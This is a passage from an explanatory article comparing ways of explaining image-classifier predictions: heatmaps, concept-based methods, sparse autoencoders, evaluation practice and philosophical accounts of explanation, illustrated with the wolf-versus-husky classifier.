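# What makes an explanation of an AI model's output good for people: heatmaps, concepts and ontologies compared

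## Three ways to explain one prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to show people why a model gave the output it did. Most current models are neural networks, which reach an answer through millions or billions of small numerical steps, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing from them. Without an explanation, a doctor who receives a diagnosis from such a model, or an engineer who has to decide whether to release it, sees only the input and the output.

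Researchers have tried to explain predictions with heatmaps, lists of named concepts, and statements tied to a formal vocabulary called an ontology. All three can convey roughly the same information, but readers have to do quite different amounts of work to understand them.

A standard example in the field is the image classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained to tell pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies. They made it a bad classifier on purpose by using training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect the snow and ignore the animals, so it labels a husky in a snowy yard as a wolf.

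A heatmap of this mistake overlays colours on the photograph, bright on the snow and dark on the dog. The colours come from an attribution method, which scores each part of an input for its influence on the output.

A concept explanation uses words instead of a picture. It lists concepts, which are properties that people have a word or a clear idea for, and scores each one by how much it counted in the model's answer. For the answer "wolf", the reader might see "snow 0.9, pointed ears 0.4" (invented numbers).

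The third format adds background knowledge from an ontology. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, quote the usual definition of an ontology, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", which means a vocabulary that defines the classes in a domain and the relations between them so that software can reason with it. An explanation linked to an ontology might read: "The model answered 'wolf' mainly because of snow. Snow is a kind of ground cover, and ground cover belongs to the background of a scene and is not part of an animal." Software with these definitions could flag the prediction as suspect without a person looking at it, and could do the same for predictions based on grass or sand.

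A heatmap shows where the influential information is, but the reader has to decide what that information is. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, give the example of a model that classifies a face as "young adult" while the heatmap highlights the teeth. The cue could be the whiteness of the teeth or the smile. A heatmap of the husky picture is ambiguous in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues say their classifier predicts "wolf" when there is snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a highlighted patch over the snow could indicate either cue.

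"Snow 0.9" is a definite answer, but it may be wrong. If the network actually responds to pale ground, it will also classify a husky on a white beach as a wolf, and someone who has read the concept list will not expect that. The ontology-linked statement inherits this error and adds assumptions of its own. For example, somebody had to decide that snow is never part of an animal, and a husky with snow in its coat is hard to fit to that rule. So a format that interprets more for the reader also contains more claims that could be false.

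That drawback may be worth accepting. Longo and colleagues argue that people without technical training care about concepts, not data, and that they learn more about a cat-and-dog classifier from "the shape of whiskers" than from a set of pixels. This is a plausible guess, but they cite no experiment to support it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies and noted that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. For comparing formats, it works best to define an explanation broadly, as anything shown to a person to convey why a model gave an output or how it generally behaves.

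That definition covers both local explanations, which concern one output, and global explanations, which concern the model's behaviour over many inputs. The heatmap, the concept list and the ontology-linked statement above are all local, since they concern one photograph. A global explanation of the same classifier would be that it predicts "wolf" for snow or pale ground and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that a local explanation suits someone who needs a particular decision justified, while a global one suits someone looking for bias or scientific insight. In practice, people often have to generalise from a few local explanations. This is risky because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters near one input may not matter globally, and vice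 versa.

Suppose that the husky photograph came with a different explanation, a heatmap over the muzzle and ears with the caption "pointed ears, grey coat". Most people would accept it because that is roughly how people recognise wolves, even though the classifier used neither feature. Such an explanation has plausibility, the degree to which it seems convincing to a person, but lacks faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computes. The heatmap over the snow is faithful but can seem implausible, because a viewer who expects a wolf detector to respond to wolves may conclude that the heatmap software is broken.

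People can easily produce explanations of the first kind without intending to deceive anyone. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which set out the distinction for language models, describes a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to write what a person would have said, and nothing in the training ties its sentences to the model it is supposed to explain. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In the husky example, a viewer who believes the explanation about ears will approve a classifier that fails in snow, and would have been better off with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right.

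An explanation should be faithful to the model, but a person also has to be able to understand and use it, which is a separate requirement from finding it convincing. A printout of every number in the network would be perfectly faithful and no use to anyone. Ribeiro and colleagues make a milder version of the point, that even a simple weighted list stops being an explanation once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it.

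Faithfulness is also much harder to measure than plausibility. A researcher can measure plausibility by asking people, but nobody can directly observe a model's "reasons" and compare them with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes current measures of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can vary across tasks and models. The husky classifier is an exception because its makers planted the fault and so know what a correct explanation has to contain.

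### Two questions the field has left open

The practical question is which format helps which people with which tasks. A heatmap might be enough for an engineer looking for a planted fault but useless to a radiologist. The question of method is how to judge quality without relying on taste if people disagree about whether an explanation is good and the convincing ones may be false.

By early 2021 there were enough surveys of explainable AI for Saeed and Omlin to review them as a group. They collected 58 papers and sorted the open problems that these raised. One of the most common requests, made in 23 of the papers, was for more formal rigour. There was no agreement on what an explanation is, so there was no established way to evaluate one, and in most cases there was no correct answer to check it against. Saeed and Omlin also report that it is hard to determine which format, or combination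 of formats, adequately describes a model's behaviour. They call for several user studies to test whether combining ontologies with explanations helps, though they trace this topic to only one of the 58 papers.

Two years later, Longo and colleagues restated the difficulty in a manifesto of 27 open problems. They write that no gold standard exists for a good explanation, and that it is difficult to compare different forms of explanation to find the most effective. As evidence that researchers seldom ask users, they cite a survey of counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to the input would have changed the output ("without the snow, the model would have answered husky"). They report that only 36 of 127 works tested such explanations with people.

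The figure is slightly off. The survey they cite, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), gives 36 of 117, or 31%. The survey also found that only 7 of the 100 papers that proposed a method compared one method with another in a user study, a result that is less well known but matters more for choosing between formats. Many of the rest that involved users compared an explanation with no explanation, which can show that an explanation is better than none but not which explanation to choose.

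Later counts are similar, though they depend heavily on what one counts. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human studies in only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. This share is probably too low, because their search relied on phrases such as "user evaluation" in titles and abstracts and missed human studies described in other words. They reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

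Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied a smaller, more uniform sample of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer fixed questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. User studies appeared in 11% of the papers. The sample excluded journals and conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. About a tenth therefore seems a fair estimate for machine-learning research, and an underestimate for the field as a whole.

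Suh and colleagues found few human evaluations, and many of those only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse one. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use explanations in their work, and 44% said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality. The same share said that explanation methods had helped them significantly, though people who like these tools may have been more likely to answer. Without a way to check quality, it is hard for users to know whether the explanations that helped them were also correct.

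### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that most evaluation in the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations into three levels by how close each comes to real use, and these levels are still a convenient way to classify evidence.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. For the wolf classifier, biologists might sort photographs from forest cameras with and without explanations, while a researcher counts how many of the model's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by another person help with the same task. This evidence is strong because it directly tests the purpose of the system, but collecting it is slow and expensive, and a result about biologists may not apply to bankers.

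*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses real people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. In forward simulation, a participant sees an explanation and a new input and predicts the model's output. For example, a participant who has seen the snow heatmap and is then shown a wolf on grass should predict "husky", even though the animal is a wolf. In counterfactual simulation, the participant says what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include a test in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. This test measures something different, because people can choose on looks alone, without any of the true beliefs about the model that they would need to predict it reliably.

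In *functionally grounded* evaluation, a program computes a formal proxy for an explanation's quality, without involving people. It might cover the snow and measure how far the score for "wolf" falls, or count the concepts in the list, on the assumption that shorter lists are clearer. Such tests take few resources and are repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or measure in question. Research has mostly reversed that order. In the sample of Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness, about five times the share with a user study.

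The levels were supposed to inform one another, with real tasks guiding the design of simplified ones and both guiding the choice of automated measures. Whether they agree in practice has to be tested, and there is reason for doubt. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn of the problem in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

It therefore helps to be clear about how much each kind of evidence can establish:

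- Philosophers and psychologists can describe what people look for in an explanation and why, but not whether a given heatmap supplies it.
- Experiments in which people predict a model's output, find its faults or identify what one of its internal features responds to can show that readers learned something true about the model. They cannot show that the knowledge would improve anyone's work.
- Experiments on decisions made with a model's help come closest to that, although a participant may do better just by following the model's advice, with the explanation contributing nothing.
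- Ratings and preferences measure plausibility, and a high rating is compatible with an explanation that is false.
- Automated metrics can test faithfulness under stated assumptions, and they say little about whether a person understood.
- A language model prompted to score explanations in place of human raters is the cheapest option. If researchers check it only against human ratings, its agreement with them shows that it can predict what people will like, including the story about the pointed ears.

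## How heatmaps and concept explanations are computed

How much a reader can conclude from the heatmap over the snow and the entry "snow 0.9" depends on what the calculations behind them measure. An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called activations. The last layer produces a score for every class, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, most layers hold their activations in a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid covers the whole picture and has high values wherever some pattern occurs. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the picture into patches and keep a list of activations for each patch.

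### Heatmaps

The simplest attribution method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, and repeated this with the square in other positions. The importance of a patch is the drop in the class score when the square hides it. Suppose that the husky classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.80 for the full photograph (the numbers are invented):

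| Hidden patch | Probability of "wolf" | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow at the bottom | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Snow on the left | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Muzzle | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Ears | 0.82 | −0.02 |

A program then colours each patch by its importance, so the snow appears bright and the dog dark. The negative value means the classifier's confidence in "wolf" was slightly higher without the ears.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When a square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car with text on it, the text produced the strongest response in the last convolutional layer, but the answer depended most on the wheel. The part of an image that produces the strongest response inside a network is therefore not always the part that most affects the output.

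Occlusion needs a separate run of the model for every position of the square, and it can miss features the model uses. If snow lies on both sides of the dog, hiding one side may barely change the output because the other is still visible, and the map will then make the snow look unimportant. A grey square is also unlike anything in ordinary training photographs, so part of the drop may be a reaction to the square itself.

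Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the repeated runs with a single backward pass through the network. This pass computes a gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Near the given picture I₀, they approximate the class score S by a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

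Each pixel's brightness in the heatmap is the absolute value of its weight in w. Unlike occlusion, this measures the effect of a tiny change. If a photograph contains so much snow that the classifier is already certain, a little more or less snow hardly affects the output, so the snow can get low values even though the answer depends on it.

Another problem is that pixel-level maps of this family hardly vary with the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which such a method gives nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer". Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to things like object parts but still record where they are. It computes one weight for each feature map and then adds up the weighted maps:

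αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Here y is the class score before it is converted to a probability, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of feature map k at grid position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. So αₖ is how much a small increase in map k affects the class score, averaged over the grid positions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, one that responds to snow, with weight 2, and one that responds to fur, with weight −1. At a position on the snow, where their activations are 3 and 0, the heatmap value is 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6. At a position on the dog, where the activations are 0.5 and 4, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 4 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU to show only evidence for the class, because negative positions probably belong to other classes in the picture.

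In the networks they studied, the result is a 14 × 14 grid of values, which they stretch over the photograph. It looks very similar to an occlusion map and takes orders of magnitude less computation. But the coarse grid limits what the map can explain. They acknowledge that a blurred patch over the cat does not show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

Grad-CAM is still used regularly, mostly as a baseline. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with Grad-CAM and seven other heatmap methods. Grad-CAM seems to work less well on vision transformers. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM's maps for transformer-based models often highlighted the entire image, even when the model's answer was correct. Several current systems also use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and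 divides it among the activations of each layer.

All these methods assign one number to each location. The husky heatmap therefore shows where the model responded but not which property of that location it responded to, and a better attribution method cannot resolve this ambiguity.

Like other local explanations, a heatmap also covers only one input. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of heatmaps for two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one. Neither map shows how important ears are for "cat" in general, so a person has to look through many maps and form an impression.

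### Pictures of what a feature responds to

Another kind of visual explanation describes part of the network, called a feature, instead of one prediction. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that responds to some pattern. In the simplest case, it is a single neuron or feature map. To identify the pattern, researchers either synthesise an image that activates the feature strongly or collect the real images that activate it most.

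Simonyan and colleagues synthesised images for whole classes. They looked for the picture I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

by starting from a blank image and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the class score. The second term, whose strength λ they chose, penalises extreme pixel values. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the same procedure for neurons and whole layers, and explains why it needs more constraints than this. Without them, the result is a noisy pattern that activates the feature strongly but resembles no photograph. Common remedies are to blur the image, or to shift and rotate it slightly, between steps. A generative model trained on real images gives the most realistic results, but then it may be unclear which details came from the network under study and which from the generative model.

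Synthetic images can separate what activates a feature from what merely tends to appear alongside it, which galleries of real images often cannot do. For example, Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine patches that most activated one feature map and found that they seemed to have little in common. But when they traced the activations back to the pixels, they saw that the feature responded to grass in the background.

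A single synthetic image can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* shows one that looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated a varied set of images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responded to fur. Real images supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no ordinary word describes it.

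On large modern networks, the older techniques, which maximise the activation, tend to produce repetitive patterns that people can barely recognise. To avoid this, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, such as photographs of the class or the patches that most activate a neuron. It can also weight the activations by their relevance to the feature, since many pictures of birds may activate grass features that don't contribute to a "beak" neuron. The method takes about 40 seconds for a class image and two to three minutes for an inner neuron, and it works on vision transformers.

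The images are much easier to recognise, but this may be partly because of the references. An image fitted to photographs of wolves will tend to look like a wolf in snow, even if the classifier ignores the wolf. The relevance weights should reduce this problem, but Görgün and colleagues use them mainly for inner neurons. Experiments are needed to test whether people can correctly work out from such images what a feature responds to.

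### Concepts chosen by people

A person who suspects that the wolf classifier relies on snow can test this with a method from Kim and colleagues. The person first collects examples of the concept, perhaps 30 photographs of snow. They then run these and a set of random photographs through the network, record the activations in one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The *concept activation vector* is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the snow examples.

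For each picture of a wolf, the question is whether the "wolf" score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. The answer is a directional derivative:

sensitivity = ∇h · v

Here v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1, and ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. Suppose the layer has only two activations, v = (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for one picture is (3, −1). The sensitivity is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.8, which is positive, so a little more "snow" would raise the network's score for "wolf".

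Kim and colleagues turn this into a global explanation with the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), which is the fraction of a class's pictures with a positive sensitivity. If five wolf pictures have sensitivities of 1.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, the score is 4/5 = 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the four positive values were all 0.001, because it measures how consistently the concept pushes towards the class, not how strongly.

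Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

A vector can pass this test and still not mean what its name suggests, because it captures whatever distinguishes the examples from the random pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the "CEO" photographs. A "snow" vector made from skiing photographs could partly represent blue sky.

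Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that TCAV finds only correlations and cannot show that a concept drives the model's decisions. This seems partly right, because the link between the vector and the word "snow" rests on correlation. But the derivative measures how the model's score responds to small movements along the vector.

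#### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV examines a network that has already been trained, whereas a concept bottleneck model is built to predict named concepts first and then compute its output from them alone. Zhang and colleagues credit the formal definition of these models to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. The original design needs training images with concept labels. Newer versions convert an existing network or use concepts suggested by a language model.

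A reader can check the second step by hand, since it is usually just a weighted sum. Suppose that a model uses three concepts and these invented formulas:

wolf = 2 × snow + 1 × pointed ears − 3 × collar

husky = 1 × pointed ears + 3 × collar

For a husky whose collar is half hidden in its fur, the model predicts snow 0.9, pointed ears 1.0 and collar 0.1. These values give scores of 2.5 for "wolf" and 1.3 for "husky", so the model outputs "wolf". If a person notices the collar and corrects that concept to 1.0, the model recomputes the scores as −0.2 for "wolf" and 4.0 for "husky", and outputs "husky".

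Correcting a concept score can only fix a mistake about what is in the picture. If the husky had no collar, every concept score would be roughly right, because there really is snow, but the model would still answer "wolf". Fixing that error would require changing the weight the model gives to snow.

Reading and correcting the model both assume that a concept score contains only the information its name states. Scores can contain other information too, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose "pointed ears" is 0.71 for most wolves and 0.74 for most huskies. A reader would take both scores to mean "probably pointed", but the second step can use the difference to tell the animals apart. Training can encourage this because it rewards correct classes, and any extra information helps the model predict them. The explanation then attributes to the ears an effect that came from something else,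 and correcting the score to 1.0 removes the hidden information.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show a possible symptom of leakage. On a dataset of bird photographs, they replaced the predicted concepts of three bottleneck models with the true values, up to 110 concepts at a time. This should improve a model's predictions if it uses its concepts as named, but two of the three models got worse. On another dataset, one of those two models identified 90% of the classes correctly, while only 40% of its top-scoring concepts were correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models had not learned the concepts faithfully. Leakage would explain the pattern, though the true values may also have been on a different numerical scale from the scores the second step had learned to use.

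### Concepts found inside the network

A list of concepts written by people includes only what they thought of, and few people would list "snow" as a property of wolves. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by starting from the network's activity. They also help when the same neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars, because the features they find can be combinations of many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Stevens and colleagues train one on activations from vision transformers. If x is the list of activations for one patch of a picture, the autoencoder computes

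f = ReLU( E(x − b) + c )

x̂ = D f + b

The first line is the encoding step. It multiplies the activations by a matrix E and produces f, which has one number for each feature in the dictionary, 24,576 in one of their autoencoders. The second line is the decoding step. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and the autoencoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by f to obtain x̂, its reconstruction of x. The lists b and c are constants that it learns along with the matrices. Training minimises

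‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity rule, penalises every active feature, so most of the numbers in f are zero. The constant λ sets how strict the rule is.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The activations (1.4, 1.4) equal 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 2.8λ. They also equal 2 times the third direction alone, which gives a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the rule selects the one with the smaller penalty, which uses a single feature. The concepts in the final explanation therefore depend partly on the researchers' preference for short descriptions. Some recent versions impose this preference more directly, by keeping only the k largest numbers in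 f and setting the rest to zero.

The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually look at the images that activate it most, which has the same problems as galleries. In CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, Stevens and colleagues found a feature they called "Brazil" because it responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the tile pattern of the Copacabana promenade, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, a model trained on pictures alone, and found a feature that also responded to Brazilian images. But the images in a standard dataset that activated it most showed lamps, so anyone who had looked only at the Brazilian images would have given it the wrong name.

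Software can also propose names for features. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a program that looks for the English word whose pattern of matches across images is most similar to the feature's activations. For each of six features from sports pictures, they picked the best of the program's top three suggestions, which involves human judgement. Some of the names fit well, such as "balls" and "jerseys". But the best suggestion was "rugby" for a feature they describe as a person with a shirt, and "flexible" for one they describe as limbs.

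An advantage of sparse autoencoders is that researchers can test whether a feature affects the output. Stevens and colleagues encode the activations, change one number in f, decode the result, and add back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changes. Then they run the rest of the original model on the edited activations. When they changed features for birds' markings, the predicted species changed as expected. In a model that labels every region of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" and leave the other labels intact.

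If suppressing a feature named "snow" lowers the model's "wolf" score, that is good evidence that the feature matters to the score. It is weaker evidence that the name is right, because the score would also fall if the feature were misnamed.

### How the choice of dataset changes an explanation

Many concept methods need a *probe dataset*, a collection of images in which people have labelled the concepts. It usually differs from the model's training data, and researchers tend to pick it because the labels already exist. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much this choice matters. They explained one scene-classification network twice with the same methods, once with ADE20k as the probe dataset and once with Pascal.

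One simple method fits a formula that predicts the network's answer from the concepts present in each image. Applied to the same network, it gave different explanations depending on which dataset supplied the concepts. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "cornfield", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, while the top concepts with Pascal included "dog".

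More elaborate methods had the same problem. One of them labels each neuron with the concept whose regions best match the places where the neuron is active. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used each dataset to compute concept activation vectors for 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Most of the vectors could identify their concept quite well within their own dataset, so poor vector quality alone doesn't explain the low similarity.

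Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k, for example. A method can use only the concepts that its probe dataset contains, and it will pick up coincidences among those images. The researchers recommend a probe dataset similar to the model's training data, but admit that very few labelled datasets are available.

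They also found that the concepts tend to be harder to learn than the scenes they are used to explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognises the bed first and infers the bedroom from it, which is doubtful if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. They trained simple classifiers for the concepts in a widely used probe dataset, using the activations of a standard network, and compared their accuracy with that of the scene classifier. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five main explanatory concepts ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet".

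A network that can hardly detect screen doors probably does not use them to recognise bathrooms. More likely, screen doors are common in pictures of bathrooms and the explanation method picked up the correlation. But the measured gap may be too large, because some concepts are small objects with few labelled examples, and a classifier trained on more examples might do better. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. In the husky example, snow and pointed ears are both presumably easy to learn, but only snow affects the answer.

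### Methods that show both where and what

A natural response to the limits of both formats is to combine them. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-TCAV*, draw heatmaps of where a network recognises a chosen concept and estimate how much it contributes to a class. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, build a concept bottleneck model that outputs a separate map for each concept. Elisha and colleagues automate more of the process with their method ConEx, which explains an existing classifier in roughly these steps:

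1. A language model suggests visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill.
2. A segmentation program looks for these attributes in images of the class and marks their outlines. ConEx keeps those that appear in at least 15% of the images and passes a further check that the concepts cover enough of the object.
3. For each remaining concept, ConEx averages the network's activations for 100 segments that show it, and subtracts the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. The difference is the concept activation vector.
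4. For a new photograph, ConEx maps where the activations match this vector. It multiplies the map by a relevance map, so that a place is bright only if the concept is present there and also matters for the class.
5. It hides the region where it found the concept and measures the relative drop in the class probability. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the concept gets a weight of (0.80 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.75.

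The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the concept maps, which a reader can also view separately. For now, ConEx can produce these maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it can construct the concept vectors but cannot show where they apply in a picture.

Elisha and colleagues suggest that choosing concepts this way may keep explanations from reflecting "incidental background artifacts". This could be a serious disadvantage for someone looking for a model's faults. A language model asked to describe wolves would probably list ears and fur, and the coverage check in the second step favors concepts that lie on the animal. ConEx's explanation of the faulty wolf classifier might therefore leave out the snow, which a plain Grad-CAM heatmap would highlight.

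SL-CBM, the model that improved when Zhang and colleagues corrected its concepts, combines heatmaps and concepts in a concept bottleneck model. It learns a heatmap for each concept and uses these maps to compute the concept scores. Its heatmap for a class is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by that concept's weight for the class. Training rewards correct classes, correct concepts, and maps that do not assign many concepts to the same place.

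This makes some failures visible. In one picture, the map for "tail" showed that the model had not found the tail, which the concept score alone could not have revealed. But the maps are imprecise. They scored 16% for overlap with outlines drawn by people, slightly below the 17% of an earlier model. SL-CBM did better, 45% against 39%, on a variant of this measure that Zhang and colleagues introduced to keep large highlighted regions from inflating the score.

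Parchami-Araghi and colleagues wanted contributions that add up exactly, and designed a network called FaCT for this purpose. They use layers of a special kind, known as B-cos layers, in which the output is always a weighted sum of the input with no constant added. The weights depend on the picture, but for any given picture the whole network amounts to one weighted sum. They then insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers and let the later layers see only its reconstruction. As a result, two equations hold for every picture:

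class score = sum of the contributions of all concepts

concept activation = sum of the contributions of all pixels

The first shows what influenced the model's output, and the second shows where it is in the image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use them to study a picture of basketball that the model classified as volleyball. An ordinary heatmap did not explain the confusion, but the list of contributions showed that several concepts, including balls, jerseys and limbs, supported both classes, while others supported only one.

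The sums are exact, but if "ball" contributes 3 points to a score of 10, removing the ball would not necessarily leave 7, because the weights would change too. Even so, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that deleting concepts in order of these contributions lowered the class score faster than deleting them in the order given by older importance measures. They also found a small set of concepts in one layer that contributed to every decision. These concepts affect the model's output, but they do not help a reader understand why the output was one class rather than another.

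FaCT's accuracy was less than 3% below that of the same networks without the autoencoder. Its main drawback is that it explains only networks built this way, so a team with an ordinary wolf classifier would have to replace the model to use FaCT.

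## What philosophers and psychologists count as a good explanation

Some of FaCT's contributions show that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out what the reader wanted to know. Philosophers have long tried to define what an explanation must contain, and psychologists have studied which explanations people prefer. They were mostly thinking of fires, diseases and planets, but their accounts also apply fairly well to classifiers.

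### Laws, contrasts and causes

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the event being explained. The premises are general laws and particular facts. For example, when someone dips a mercury thermometer in hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that both materials expand with heat, mercury more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the tube widens first, so the mercury drops, and then the mercury warms and rises.

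A sound explanation, in their view, has to meet four conditions:

1. The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

For the husky picture, the derivation would be that the classifier outputs "wolf" for every picture with snow at the bottom, this picture has snow at the bottom, and so the output is "wolf". The entry "snow 0.9" concerns a single picture and contains no law, so the reader has to guess whether snow always has this effect. Hempel and Oppenheim raise the same objection to saying that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. They hold that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction, and nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.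 Forward simulation tests explanations of models in much the same way.

However, few classifiers follow a law without exceptions. "Snow usually leads to 'wolf'" is a statistical law, and Hempel and Oppenheim leave aside explanations based on such laws.

Van Fraassen (1980) starts from the question instead of the argument, in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* and the chapter that follows it. A why-question has a topic (the fact to explain) and a contrast class (the alternatives the speaker has in mind). It also depends on what kind of reason the speaker wants. The answer to "Why does the blood circulate?" can be "because the heart pumps it" or "to bring oxygen to the tissues". Similarly, the answer to "Why 'wolf' rather than 'husky'?" is "because of the snow" for someone asking about the picture, and "because every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow" for someone asking about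 the model's history.

A good answer should be likely to be true, favour the topic over its alternatives, and do so better than other available answers. An answer can favour the topic without making it more probable. In one of van Fraassen's examples, ten of a thousand possible outcomes each have a probability of 9.9%. New information lowers one of these to 9.0% and brings every other outcome to about 0.1%. The information strongly favours that one outcome over the others, even though its probability fell.

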